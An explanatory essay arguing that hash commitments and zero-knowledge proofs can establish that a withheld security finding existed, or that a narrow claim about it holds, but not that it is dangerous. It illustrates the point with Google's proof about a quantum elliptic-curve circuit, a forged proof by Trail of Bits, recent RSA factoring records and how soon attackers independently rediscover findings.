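# Why proving a result existed does not prove it was dangerous

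## What a claim to hold a dangerous finding asserts, and what a hash can prove

A withheld finding is a result that its holder announces without the details, saying that someone could misuse them. It might be a flaw in widely used software or a faster way to break a cipher. Security researchers routinely hold back details for weeks or months while a vendor prepares a fix. AI companies now withhold findings too. In a joint statement with Anthropic on December 5, 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

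Someone who withholds a finding but wants outsiders to believe in it needs a substitute for publication. Cryptography offers two. A commitment is a short published value, usually a hash (a kind of digital fingerprint), that fixes a secret document without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a precisely stated claim about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. But most people who hear about a withheld finding want to know whether it is dangerous, which neither tool is designed to show.

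### Five claims in one sentence

"We found something dangerous" sounds like a single claim. It contains at least five:

1. A document setting out the finding exists, and it is no newer than a stated date.
2. What the document says is true.
3. The people who would misuse the finding lack it now and would not soon reach it themselves. Call this novelty to attackers.
4. Having it would raise their chance of success above what they could manage without it. This rise is the counterfactual uplift.
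5. A successful misuse would do a great deal of harm, given who is exposed and what defences exist. This is severity.

Some of these can easily be true while others are false. A researcher can write up an attack in good faith that fails on the real system. An attack can work but already have been in criminal use for a year. It can be new but add nothing to what an attacker can do, because the same program has an easier hole that nobody has fixed. It can also be new, working and very helpful to an attacker, but only against a device that forty people own.

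What people usually mean by "dangerous" is that the world would suffer more harm if the finding reached attackers than if it did not. Written as a formula:

added expected harm = number of attempts × (p1 − p0) × harm per success

Here p1 is an attacker's chance of success with the finding, and p0 is the chance without it. The baseline p0 accounts for everything an attacker can already do with public knowledge, existing tools and ordinary skill.

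Risk analysts use the same ingredients. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) compute risk by multiplying how often someone starts a harmful chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. They first estimate a baseline with little or no use of AI, then estimate how much AI adds. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) use an explicit subtraction to find how much an AI assistant adds to the risk of large-scale harm. If *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* is the expected damage per success, the risk without the assistant is *a* × *D* × the average chance of success without it, averaged over how much time different attackers put in. The risk with the assistant has the same form, but uses the average chance of success with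 it. Subtracting the first risk from the second gives *a* × *D* × the difference in average chances, which is the formula above with "assistant" in place of "finding".

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year against some kind of system, 2% of them succeed, and each success costs $10 million. A finding that would raise the success rate to 5% would add 100 × 0.03 × $10 million, or $30 million a year, in expected harm.

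We can now see which of the five claims affect the added harm. If the document is wrong, its attack does not work and p1 stays at 2%. If attackers already have the finding, p0 is also 5%, so the added harm is zero however severe each success may be. If attackers who already know the trick make half of the attempts, p0 averages 3.5%, the gap shrinks to 1.5 points, and the added harm drops to $15 million. Counterfactual uplift is the gap between p1 and p0, and severity is the last factor. The document's date does not affect any term.

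The formula oversimplifies a little by holding the number of attempts and the harm per success fixed. Clymer and colleagues list a fixed number of attempts among their assumptions and concede that some of those assumptions are false. In practice, a finding that makes an attack easy may draw in people who would never have tried. Murray and colleagues therefore treat the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker as separate variables. The cyberattack models in a companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), suggest that changes in these quantities matter. AI raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the rise, and no single factor accounted for most of it.

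The fix is to compute the whole product twice, with and without the finding, and subtract. If the finding in the example also raised attempts from 100 to 150, the expected harm would rise from $20 million to $75 million, so the finding would add $55 million instead of $30 million. The short formula is still the right place to start, because it separates questions that people tend to confuse. But an easy attack can attract new attackers, so the finding could add some harm even where every existing attacker already knows the trick.

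### How a hash commitment works

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length. SHA3-512, a current standard, returns 512 bits, usually written as 128 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a string that looks unrelated.

To commit to a document *m*, the holder goes through these steps:

1. Pick a long random value *r*, say 256 bits, and keep it secret along with *m*.
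2. Compute C = H(r, m), where H is the hash function.
3. Post C somewhere public that fixes the date.
4. Later, if ever, open the commitment by publishing *r* and *m*. Anyone can then recompute H(r, m) and see whether it equals C.

Halevi and Micali, in *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing*, compare a commitment to a locked box. The sender puts a message in the box, locks it and gives it to the receiver. The receiver cannot read the message, and the sender can no longer change it. To open the commitment, the sender later hands over the key.

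The random value *r* keeps the receiver from reading the message, a property cryptographers call *hiding*. If the holder published H(m) alone, anyone could test a guess about *m* by hashing it and comparing the results. If the document were a single line naming a program and a faulty function inside it, an attacker could hash a million candidate lines on a laptop in seconds and see which one matched. Halevi and Micali reject the bare hash because even a receiver with modest computing power can use it to rule out candidates. With *r* included, someone who guesses the document exactly must also guess 256 random bits to confirm it.

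Even this needs a further assumption. The usual demand on a hash function is that nobody can find two inputs with the same output, and a function can meet that demand while leaking part of its input. For example, if a good hash function is modified to also print the first ten bits of its input, finding two inputs with the same output is no easier than before, but the function now reveals ten bits of the secret. Halevi and Micali avoid this with a more elaborate construction. The sender hashes a long random string and publishes the hash along with a simple function that maps the string to a fingerprint of the message. They prove that this hides the message almost perfectly, even from a receiver with unlimited computing power. In everyday practice, people use the simpler H(r, m) and assume that a modern hash function behaves like a random one. That assumption is reasonable, and nothing later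 in the argument depends on doubting it.

The sender's inability to change the message is called *binding*. Here, the holder might try to cheat by preparing two documents in advance, one alarming and one dull, that give the same C, and later opening whichever is more useful. Such pairs must exist, since there are infinitely many possible documents and only finitely many 512-bit strings, but binding means that nobody can find one in practice. A brute-force search would take roughly 2^256 tries.

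Haitner, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Statistically Hiding Commitments and Statistical Zero-Knowledge Arguments from Any One-Way Function*, note that no scheme can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If C were compatible with only one document, such an opponent could find it by trying every document. If C were compatible with many, a holder with unlimited computing power could find a second one and switch to it. At least one guarantee therefore always depends on some computation being too hard to carry out, and if a finding stays sealed for years, that computation must remain too hard for that whole time.

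The date comes from the posting, since nothing in C shows when anyone computed it. The holder can post C in a newspaper notice, on a public blockchain or through an independent timestamping service, so long as they cannot backdate the entry. The holder's own word is weaker evidence. On the public ledger where Anthropic (2026) lists hashes of software flaws that its models have found, for example, the "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Even a reliable posting gives only the latest possible date for the document, which may be much older.

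### What the check can and cannot see

Until the holder opens the commitment, C proves nothing, not even that a document exists, because anyone can randomly generate 128 plausible characters and post them. When the holder publishes *r* and *m* and the hash matches C, this proves that the holder had fixed this exact text by the date C was posted.

Commitments work well for settling disputes about who found something first or whether someone quietly edited a prediction. If a flaw becomes public in March, for example, and a company opens a commitment from January that describes it, nobody can say that the company made up its story afterwards.

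The check takes only C, *r* and *m*, computes one hash and compares two strings. If those three inputs stay the same, the result does too, even if the vendor repaired the flaw the night before the opening or a criminal group has been using it since last spring. The number of people who use the affected program also makes no difference. Because the result cannot change with these facts, the check carries no information about them, and the same is true of every claim on the list except the one about the document and its date.

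Three people might each post a commitment on the same day and announce that they have found a serious attack on a popular mail server.

Priya has a real attack. It works on the current version, and nobody else knows about it.

Tom sincerely believes in his finding, but it is mistaken. He tested it on a copy of the program where he had accidentally left a safety check off, and it fails against every server in use.

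Lena has copied a page from a security textbook. The technique it describes is real, but every attacker who could use it learned it years ago.

Each of them picks a random value, computes a hash and posts 128 characters. Nobody can tell the three strings apart. Priya's document runs to forty pages and Lena's to one, but the strings have the same length. A year later all three open their commitments, and all three hashes match. Using the earlier numbers, with 100 attempts a year and $10 million per success:

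| Document | Opens correctly | p0 | p1 | Added expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's working attack | Yes | 2% | 5% | $30 million |
| Tom's mistaken attack | Yes | 2% | 2% | $0 |
| Lena's textbook page | Yes | 2% | 2% | $0 |

Once the documents are out, readers can run Tom's attack and see it fail, and they can search the literature and recognise Lena's page. They could do both just as well if nobody had ever posted a commitment. During the year the findings were secret, when people had to decide how worried to be, the three cases looked identical.

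Tom's situation has a precedent in 1610, when Galileo sent other scholars a jumbled string of letters to stake his claim to a discovery he was not ready to publish. Mental Floss' *How A Misinterpreted Anagram Predicted The Moons of Mars* recounts that the letters spelled a Latin sentence saying he had observed the highest planet to be threefold. He meant Saturn, the outermost planet then known. The sentence matched the letters, but its claim was wrong. Astronomy's *July 30, 1610* (2026) explains that the two companions he thought he saw on either side of Saturn were its rings. An anagram also makes a poor commitment, because the same letters can spell other sentences. Johannes Kepler, who received the anagram, rearranged it into a message about moons of Mars. A modern hash would have prevented Kepler's misreading, but it could not have shown whether Galileo was right about Saturn.

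According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry and its hash stay on the company's ledger even after the company retracts the finding or learns that it duplicates a known issue.

A commitment can be some evidence that a finding is dangerous, because a holder who is bluffing risks embarrassment when it is opened. A laboratory with a reputation to lose probably would not commit to a textbook page and promise to open it on a set date. But this pressure works only if the holder has promised a date and people will enforce it, since a commitment can otherwise stay unopened. It does not prevent honest mistakes, and it is weaker if the holder can post many commitments and open only the flattering ones. Someone with a hundred half-tested ideas could commit to all of them and open the one that happened to work. Any evidence of danger therefore comes from the holder's reputation and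 promises, which an observer has to judge separately from the hash.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment shows nothing until its holder opens it, and opening it reveals the finding. A zero-knowledge proof offers a way around this. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) introduced the idea as an exchange between a prover, who tries to show that a statement is true, and a verifier, who checks. The exchange must have three properties. *Completeness* means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier ends up convinced. *Soundness* means that if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with very small probability. If a cheating prover has a one-half chance of passing each round, its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a million. *Zero knowledge* means that the verifier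 learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The test is whether the verifier could produce, without the prover, a record that nobody could feasibly tell from the real exchange, since an exchange the verifier could have written alone cannot have taught it the secret.

With a variant called a proof of knowledge, Priya could prove that she holds some *r* and *m* that hash to C without revealing either. This would show that C isn't just random characters, but Tom and Lena could prove the same about their hashes. To distinguish herself from them, Priya would have to prove something about her document's contents, which she would first have to state as a precise mathematical condition that a computer can check. Google did this for a quantum circuit that it chose not to publish.

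The proved statement is the exact formal claim that such a proof establishes. It needs its own name because people usually draw broader conclusions from a proof. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted their proofs to replace a trusted party who would tell the verifier whether the prover was being truthful. A proof replaces that party only for the proved statement. A trusted expert who had read Priya's forty pages could also tell you whether criminals were likely to know the trick already and how many mail servers were exposed.

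## What a zero-knowledge proof adds, and where its statement ends

In March 2026 a team led by Google Quantum AI announced a design that reduces the resources a future quantum computer would need to break the cryptography protecting Bitcoin and Ethereum. The team kept the design secret but published a zero-knowledge proof about it. The case shows how much such a proof can establish about a withheld finding, and how much more reasoning it takes to conclude that the finding is dangerous.

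### The finding and the proved statement

A Bitcoin owner holds a secret number *k*. The matching public key is a point *Q* on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding together *k* copies of a fixed starting point *G* gives *Q*. Computing *Q* from *k* is quick, but no publicly known method can recover a 256-bit *k* from *Q* on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. Anyone who could recover *k* could sign payments as the owner.

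Shor's algorithm, a quantum method from 1994, would find *k* on a large enough quantum computer. Roughly, the machine prepares a superposition of a huge number of pairs (*a*, *b*), computes *aG* + *bQ* for all of them together, and uses a Fourier transform to pick out a pattern that reveals *k*. Nearly all the computation is in the middle step, which adds curve points over and over.

The computing resources the attack needs depend mostly on the number of logical qubits and the number of Toffoli gates. Logical qubits are error-corrected units of quantum memory, each built from hundreds of physical qubits. Toffoli gates are resource-intensive operations that largely set the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) compares its result with the best published designs. One needed only 1,100 logical qubits but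 more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Another needed about 200 million gates but more than twice as many qubits. Google announced two circuits for the whole attack, one with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the other with at most 1,450 and 70 million.

The proof covers something smaller than the whole attack. For the version with fewer qubits, the proved statement is that Google holds a circuit, fixed by a published hash, that

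- uses at most 2,700,000 gates of the expensive kind, 1,175 logical qubits and 17,000,000 operations in total; and
- correctly adds points on Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, for all 9,024 test inputs, which a fixed rule derives from the circuit itself.

The statement for the other version has the same form, with limits of 2,100,000 gates and 1,425 qubits. The gate limit applies to the average over the 9,024 tests, because some gates run only under certain conditions.

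To prove this, Google wrote an ordinary program that takes the secret circuit as input. The program hashes the circuit, generates the test inputs, simulates the circuit on each one, and checks the answers and the counts. Ordinary computers usually cannot simulate large quantum circuits, so Google restricted itself to a type they can simulate, which the paper calls a "kickmix" circuit. The team then ran the program inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is software that produces a proof that a particular program ran correctly on some hidden input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

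If a circuit gives the wrong answer on more than 1% of all inputs, 9,024 random tests will almost certainly expose it. Such a circuit passes a single test with probability below 0.99, and all of them with probability below 0.99^9024. Since ln 0.99 is about −0.01005, that bound is about e^(−90.7), which is slightly under 2^(−130), or about 4 in 10^40.

So many tests are needed because no outsider chooses them. They come from the circuit's own bytes, so a cheat could make a trivial change to a bad circuit, get a fresh set of tests, and repeat until one set happened to contain no failures. A set of 1,000 tests would miss such a circuit one time in 23,000, so the cheat would need about 23,000 attempts. With 9,024 tests, it would take about 2^130 attempts, which nobody can carry out. The argument assumes, as everyday hash commitments do, that the function used to derive the tests behaves like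 a random one.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the error rate falls. A circuit that was wrong on one input in a thousand would pass all the tests about one time in 8,000, so a cheat who kept trying could eventually get one through. Google did not need to rule out such circuits, because Shor's algorithm still works when a small share of the additions are wrong, and an attacker whose run fails can try again.

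### From one addition to stolen coins

"This threatens cryptocurrencies" is a long way from "this circuit adds points on a curve". The first part of the route is arithmetic. A 256-bit attack needs 512 controlled additions, 256 for each of the two numbers *a* and *b*. A standard trick handles them in groups of *w*, at an extra cost of 3 × 2^*w* gates per group for looking up precomputed points. The circuit can also replace the first group with a simple lookup and leave the last three to an ordinary computer. The total is

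gates for the attack = (gates per addition + 3 × 2^*w*) × (512/*w* − 4)

Google's best choice is *w* = 16, which gives 28 grouped additions. The circuit with fewer qubits then needs (2,700,000 + 196,608) × 28, or about 81 million gates, which is within the announced 90 million. The other circuit needs about 64 million, within the announced 70 million. The attack also needs 16 more qubits than the addition does, which raises the total from 1,175 to 1,191 for the first circuit and from 1,425 to 1,441 for the second.

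After the arithmetic come the machine and its surroundings. The table sets out the whole chain.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google holds a circuit within the stated counts that passes all 9,024 tests | Proved | The zero-knowledge proof, provided its software is sound |
| The circuit adds points correctly on at least 99% of inputs | Inferred, with near certainty | The 2^(−130) bound |
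| 28 such additions and some standard parts make a complete attack within the announced counts | Inferred | Published techniques |
| Fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in minutes | Inferred | A calculation from assumed hardware |
| Error rates will stay low enough across a machine of that size | Forecast | Results on much smaller machines |
| Someone will build the machine while valuable coins still depend on this curve | Forecast | Judgement about engineering and about how fast blockchains change |

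Symbolic Software, a cryptography consultancy, points out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* that the proof does not cover the complete attack, so it would miss an error in the other parts. The proof does leave out the Fourier transform and the processing on ordinary computers. The firm also lists modular inversion, a kind of division, among the unchecked parts, but this seems to be a mistake. Adding two curve points requires such a division, so a fault there would show up in the tests.

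Symbolic Software also wants a fuller argument about how errors build up when the attack chains 28 additions, each only approximately correct. The worry is fair, but it probably doesn't change much. If the errors simply add, 28 additions that each go wrong 1% of the time would spoil at most about 28% of runs, and a thief would have to repeat a failed run. The step from one addition to the full attack therefore looks safe, but it is an inference that the proof does not check.

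The hardware estimate depends on more assumptions. Babbush and colleagues assume superconducting qubits, each connected to four neighbours on a flat chip, with an error in about one operation in a thousand. They estimate that this hardware would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, while the earlier estimate they compare it with was about 9 million. For the running time, they assume that the control system reacts in 10 microseconds and add 50%, which gives 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23.

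A thief could do half of that work before knowing whose key to attack, because the first half depends only on numbers that every user shares. The remaining half would take 9 or 12 minutes. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief with a fast machine might steal a payment before it is recorded. If the first large machines use neutral atoms or trapped ions, whose basic operations are 100 to 1,000 times slower, the team expects them to threaten only coins whose public keys have been visible for a long time. The threat from the same circuit therefore depends on which kind of hardware matures first, and the proof does not cover hardware.

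Nobody has built a machine close to this size. Symbolic Software notes that engineers have reached the required error rates on small systems, but keeping them that low across 500,000 qubits raises unsolved problems with wiring, cooling and interference between qubits. Some proposed designs would need closer to 100,000 physical qubits, according to Babbush and colleagues, but these designs depend on connections between qubits that nobody has yet demonstrated in superconducting devices. The forecast could be wrong in either direction, and checking the proof more carefully would not reduce that uncertainty.

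### Why Google took this route, and what it costs

Google's team had previously published its full methods for breaking 2048-bit RSA, another widely used cryptosystem. Babbush and colleagues explain that the team stopped because attackers could use detailed circuits once the hardware exists. But they thought publishing nothing was also dangerous. If people believe an attack needs far more qubits than it does, they may put off replacing vulnerable cryptography, and replacing it takes years.

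*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) points out that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone can soon break it could do damage by itself. The proof let Google substantiate its estimates while withholding the circuits. The company also consulted the US government before publishing and urged other research teams to use the same approach.

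The team compares its choice with coordinated disclosure, in which researchers hold back a flaw's details while a vendor prepares a fix. Researchers often wait longer than the usual few months when the fix requires new hardware or a change to a technical standard, and Google argues that elliptic-curve cryptography is such a case. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on judgements about how long the repair will take and who would benefit from the details, and the proved statement includes neither.

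Symbolic Software accepts that Google had good reasons and calls the team very credible, but it objects to the precedent. Cryptographers normally publish an attack so that others can improve it, refute it or find mistakes in the reasoning around it. With a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders can only verify a claim that the prover has chosen and worded, which the firm describes as a move from auditor to verifier. A less careful team could cite that precedent, choose a true statement that is easy to prove, and surround it with alarming conclusions that nobody can check.

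The firm called for independent teams to reproduce the estimates from public research, but it did not wait for that before telling clients to design new systems with post-quantum cryptography, meaning schemes built to resist quantum computers. Clients who ignore a correct warning may permanently lose secrets, which is worse than the larger keys and some extra engineering they would take on if the warning proved premature. The recommendation therefore makes sense even for someone who thinks Google's forecast is only moderately likely to be right.

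### A valid proof of a false claim

Two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof of an apparently much better circuit. Google's original checking software accepted the proof, according to the company's *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*. The claimed circuit added curve points using 8.3 million operations, 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates.

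The claim was false. The circuit contained almost 6 million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's. It also used operations that no quantum computer could perform, so it wasn't a valid quantum circuit. Trail of Bits had found bugs in the program that simulated and measured the circuits. Some made it possible to hide an input's true gate count, and others let through operations the program should have rejected.

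| | Google, fewer gates | Google, fewer qubits | Trail of Bits' forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | 17,000,000 | 17,000,000 | 8,300,000 |
| Logical qubits | 1,425 | 1,175 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates, as proved | 2,100,000 | 2,700,000 | 0 |

The cryptography correctly established that Google's program had run on some hidden input and accepted it. But the program's acceptance did not mean the same thing as the English sentence about circuits. A reader who believes "Google holds a circuit with at most 2,700,000 gates" is relying on a claim about the program as well as on the proof. Every step in the table comes after that reliance on the program.

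Google fixed the bugs and patched its proof, and Trail of Bits reports that the scientific claims are unaffected. The forgery showed that a false claim could have passed the original check, but it gave no reason to think that Google had made one, and Google's numbers did not come from those bugs. Google had also published its simulator and clear instructions for generating proofs, and Trail of Bits says this openness allowed it to find the problem. If Google had also kept the checking program secret, the proof would have looked just as convincing, but people would have had less reason to trust it.

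The proof system itself relies on elliptic curves, and Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge their proof. No such computer exists, so the proof is safe for now, but someone who first examined it after one was built would have reason to doubt it.

Trail of Bits describes zero-knowledge proofs as moving trust from experts who have read a circuit to a programming language, a compiler, a proof system and the experts who understand those. For a narrow technical claim, this can be a very good trade, because many more people can inspect public software than can see a secret circuit. But the person behind the forgery, who understood Google's proof well enough to defeat it, still could not say whether Google was justified in withholding the circuit, because that would have required knowing what was in it.

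### Why "dangerous" has no formal relation

Every zero-knowledge proof needs a formal relation, a precise rule that takes a public statement *x* and a secret *w* and returns yes or no. The prover shows that it knows a *w* for which the rule returns yes. Someone has to specify the rule completely before the proof begins, and its answer can depend only on *x* and *w*.

| Claim | Public *x* | Secret *w* | Rule |
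|---|---|---|---|
| "I hold the document behind this hash" | C | *r* and *m* | H(*r*, *m*) = C |
| "I can factor this number" | N | *p* and *q*, both above 1 | *p* × *q* = N |
| "I hold a cheap circuit for adding points" | A hash and limits on size | The circuit | Google's program accepts it |
| "My finding is dangerous" | ? | The finding | ? |

Examining the circuit alone cannot fill the last row, because the danger also depends on whether blockchains still use vulnerable signatures. Suppose Google holds the same file in two worlds. In one, Bitcoin and Ethereum still use their present signatures. In the other, every blockchain has moved to post-quantum cryptography and users have transferred all their coins. The file has the same hash, passes the same tests and yields a valid proof in both worlds, but in the second it could not help anyone steal a coin. Any rule based only on the circuit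 would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be wrong in one of them.

The formula for added expected harm shows what information is missing. The finding affects p1, an attacker's chance of success with it, but p1 also depends on how well the target defends itself. The baseline p0, the number of attempts and the harm per success depend mostly on what attackers already know, what they want and who is exposed.

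The prover could add some of those facts to *x*. Bitcoin's ledger is public, for instance, and Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoin locked by an old type of script that leaves the public key visible. A broader rule could take the ledger as input and confirm that the secret circuit works on the curve protecting those coins, which would bring the proof closer to a statement about harm.

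A zero-knowledge proof would not fully establish that the finding was dangerous, because no ledger records what criminals and spy agencies know. A prover can show that it has something by using it, but it has no comparable way to show that other people lack it, since its own secret data would be the same either way. If the prover enters "p0 = 2%" into *x*, the proof establishes only that the finding would be dangerous if 2% were correct. An intelligence agency could sign the estimate, and the proof could check the signature. But then the public would be trusting the agency's judgement, and the proof would add only that nobody had altered the estimate.

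The same limit applies to the three people from earlier who each claimed to have an attack on a mail server. Priya's attack worked, Tom's failed on every server in use, and Lena had copied hers from a textbook. Priya could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that her attack takes control of the current version of the program. Tom couldn't prove that, so the proof would distinguish her from him, which the hash could not do. But if Lena's textbook technique still worked on the current version, she could prove the same thing as Priya. Tom could also prove that his attack works on his own altered copy, with the safety check switched off. His proof would be valid, but anyone who failed to notice which copy the statement named would wrongly conclude that his attack worked on servers in use.

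### Demonstrations that come close to showing harm

One objection is that some demonstrations seem to make a formal definition of danger unnecessary, such as when a researcher breaks a code in public or takes over a fully updated server that a stranger set up.

Public factoring challenges are the clearest example. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of recovering two large primes from their product. In 1991 RSA Security published a list of such products and offered prizes for factoring them. Someone other than the solver has to choose the numbers, because anyone can multiply two primes and then pretend to have factored the result. Factoring a large challenge number can take months of computing, but checking the answer takes one multiplication.

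On September 3, 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X and wrote that it divided RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number. Anyone could confirm this by dividing, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* explained. Lu credited his method to "good old paper and pencil", and the magazine guessed that he had tried primes at random until one worked. That cannot be right, since there are more than 10^127 primes of that length. A later report by kjfriedo, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, credited graphics processors (GPUs) and AI agents. The factor is correct regardless of how Lu found it.

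How Lu got his result matters a great deal to anyone who uses RSA. If he discovered a fundamentally better way to factor, much larger keys might be factored next. If he ran a known method on a lot of hardware, the result is some evidence of his budget but little evidence about whether keys in use are safe.

Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) broke the record again. *RSA-896* reports factoring an 896-bit challenge number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on September 19, and prints both primes. Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used idle GPUs, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Anyone can multiply the primes, get RSA-896 and be certain that Weis had the factors. The primes don't show whether Claude invented a new branch of mathematics or helped run an old program.

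Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs, and the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. A summary of Weis's fuller account, technews (2026), in *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話*, identifies the software as CADO-NFS, an implementation of the number field sieve, the best publicly known method for numbers of this size. The job used up to 2,048 GPUs when they were not needed for more important work. This is consistent with the reported total, since 30 GPU-years in ten days is an average of about 1,100 GPUs. Weis stated that the work did not meaningfully speed up the underlying algorithm.

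We can check this explanation against what the known method should cost. Its running time grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where N is the number to factor. By this formula, RSA-260 should take about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-250, the previous record, from 2020. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set that record, gave Scientific American an estimate of roughly three times. RSA-896 should take another 2.6 times as much as RSA-260. These are modest steps, well within reach of someone with a few thousand modern GPUs. The security estimate in *New RSA number factored* points the same way. It puts an 862-bit key, the size of RSA-260, at a level of about 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 keys of an ordinary cipher. That is expensive, but people with data centres can do it.

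The keys that protect most websites have 2,048 bits. By the same formula, such a key is about 35 billion times as hard to factor as RSA-896, and would take around a trillion GPU-years at Weis's rate. A 1,024-bit key, an older size still used in some neglected equipment, is only about 30 times as hard and would take roughly 900 GPU-years, or five or six months on 2,048 GPUs. These rough extrapolations ignore practical obstacles such as memory, but they agree with Weis's conclusion that 2,048-bit keys are unaffected while organisations with large data centres could threaten 1,024-bit ones.

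So RSA-896 was mostly a demonstration of more computing, made easier by an AI model that could do the programming. Easier programming matters because it lets more people attempt such a job. But observers learned all this from Weis's description of the method and its cost, together with decades of published work on factoring. He could have posted the same two primes even if he had secretly found a method that could break 2048-bit keys in an hour and had used it on RSA-896 to avoid alarming anyone.

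Later that autumn, AI agents did find better methods. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that agents working with cryptographers had found easier ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and factor keys of that size. Keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure. A new method can therefore matter less to most users than a layperson would expect, and running an old method can matter more to the owner of an ageing device. It is useful to ask whether a record came from a new method or more computing, but the answer isn't enough to predict how much harm will follow.

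The objection is much stronger for a better demonstration. If someone factored RSA-2048, a challenge number the same size as the keys in common use, every security team would rightly treat it as an emergency. It would be absurd to dismiss the result because no formal relation defines danger.

But the demonstration would alarm them largely because of what they already know. They know that banks, governments and websites use keys of this size, and that no public method comes close to breaking them, so they would assume that most attackers have no such method. From the two primes, they would learn the one missing fact, that somebody can break such a key. Combined with what they already knew, this would be almost enough to conclude that the finding was dangerous, though some uncertainty would remain. If each key cost $1 billion to break, a few governments would be at risk of losing their most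 valuable secrets, but nobody would spend that much to read an ordinary person's email.

Running an exploit on popular software is similar. A fair test might have an independent engineer install the current version on a clean machine, hide a random password there, and ask the researcher to retrieve it over the internet. Success would be excellent evidence that the attack works on that machine. To judge the danger, an observer would still need to know how many people run the program with the same settings, whether a firewall would usually stop the attack, and how soon the vendor could release a fix.

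The observer would also need to know who else has the exploit. Babbush and colleagues mention earlier research on zero-knowledge proofs of software flaws, which seems to have tested the idea on already reported flaws. Those proofs could be valid even though any attacker could have looked up the flaw.

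## Whether attackers already know the finding or soon will

If the people who would misuse a finding already have it, p0 equals p1 and the finding adds nothing to what they can do. A commitment cannot rule this out, because its date shows only that the person who made it had the finding by then. Someone else may have had the same idea a year earlier without telling anyone or posting anything.

Google's withheld circuits show that someone can have a finding without outsiders knowing. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher behind the circuits, found the more efficient method about a year before June 2026, roughly nine months before Google published its proof, according to Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*. If a stranger had worked out the same design in the autumn of 2025 and posted a hash of it, the hash would have been a valid commitment. Google would already have had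 the design for months, but the stranger could honestly have believed that nobody else had it.

In software security, people often know about a flaw without disclosing it. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained 14 years of records from a private group of exploit developers that they call BUSBY. They could trace the dates for 127 of its exploits. Outsiders eventually found and disclosed the flaws behind 63 of them. In 37 of those cases, BUSBY had known about the flaw for more than a year, and in one case for more than nine years. An outsider who posted a valid commitment on the day of discovery would still have found the flaw after BUSBY did.

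### How Google's secret lasted two months

Google proved that it had a circuit for adding points on Bitcoin's curve within certain size limits. About two months later, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a complete design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). Schrottenloher reports slightly more qubits than Google and about a tenth fewer of the resource-intensive Toffoli gates.

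| Circuit for one addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Most of the computation in adding two curve points comes from multiplying two numbers so that the product overwrites one of them. Earlier designs did this by computing an inverse with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly halves, swaps and subtracts a pair of numbers. The quantum computer had to keep a second pair of numbers in memory throughout. Schrottenloher uses two circuits instead. The first runs Euclid's algorithm and records only the steps it takes, such as "halve" or "swap". The second applies those steps to a different pair of numbers, which gives the product directly. This saves memory and several multiplications.

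He took the idea from a paper that, Gidney explains, Google's own team had published a few months before the proof, while working on a different quantum algorithm that also depends on efficient multiplication. Google's March paper also described the overall layout of the attack and the exact resource counts to aim for. The team knew that anyone who read its previous papers and connected the ideas could reconstruct the circuits, and it did not expect the circuits to stay secret through the year.

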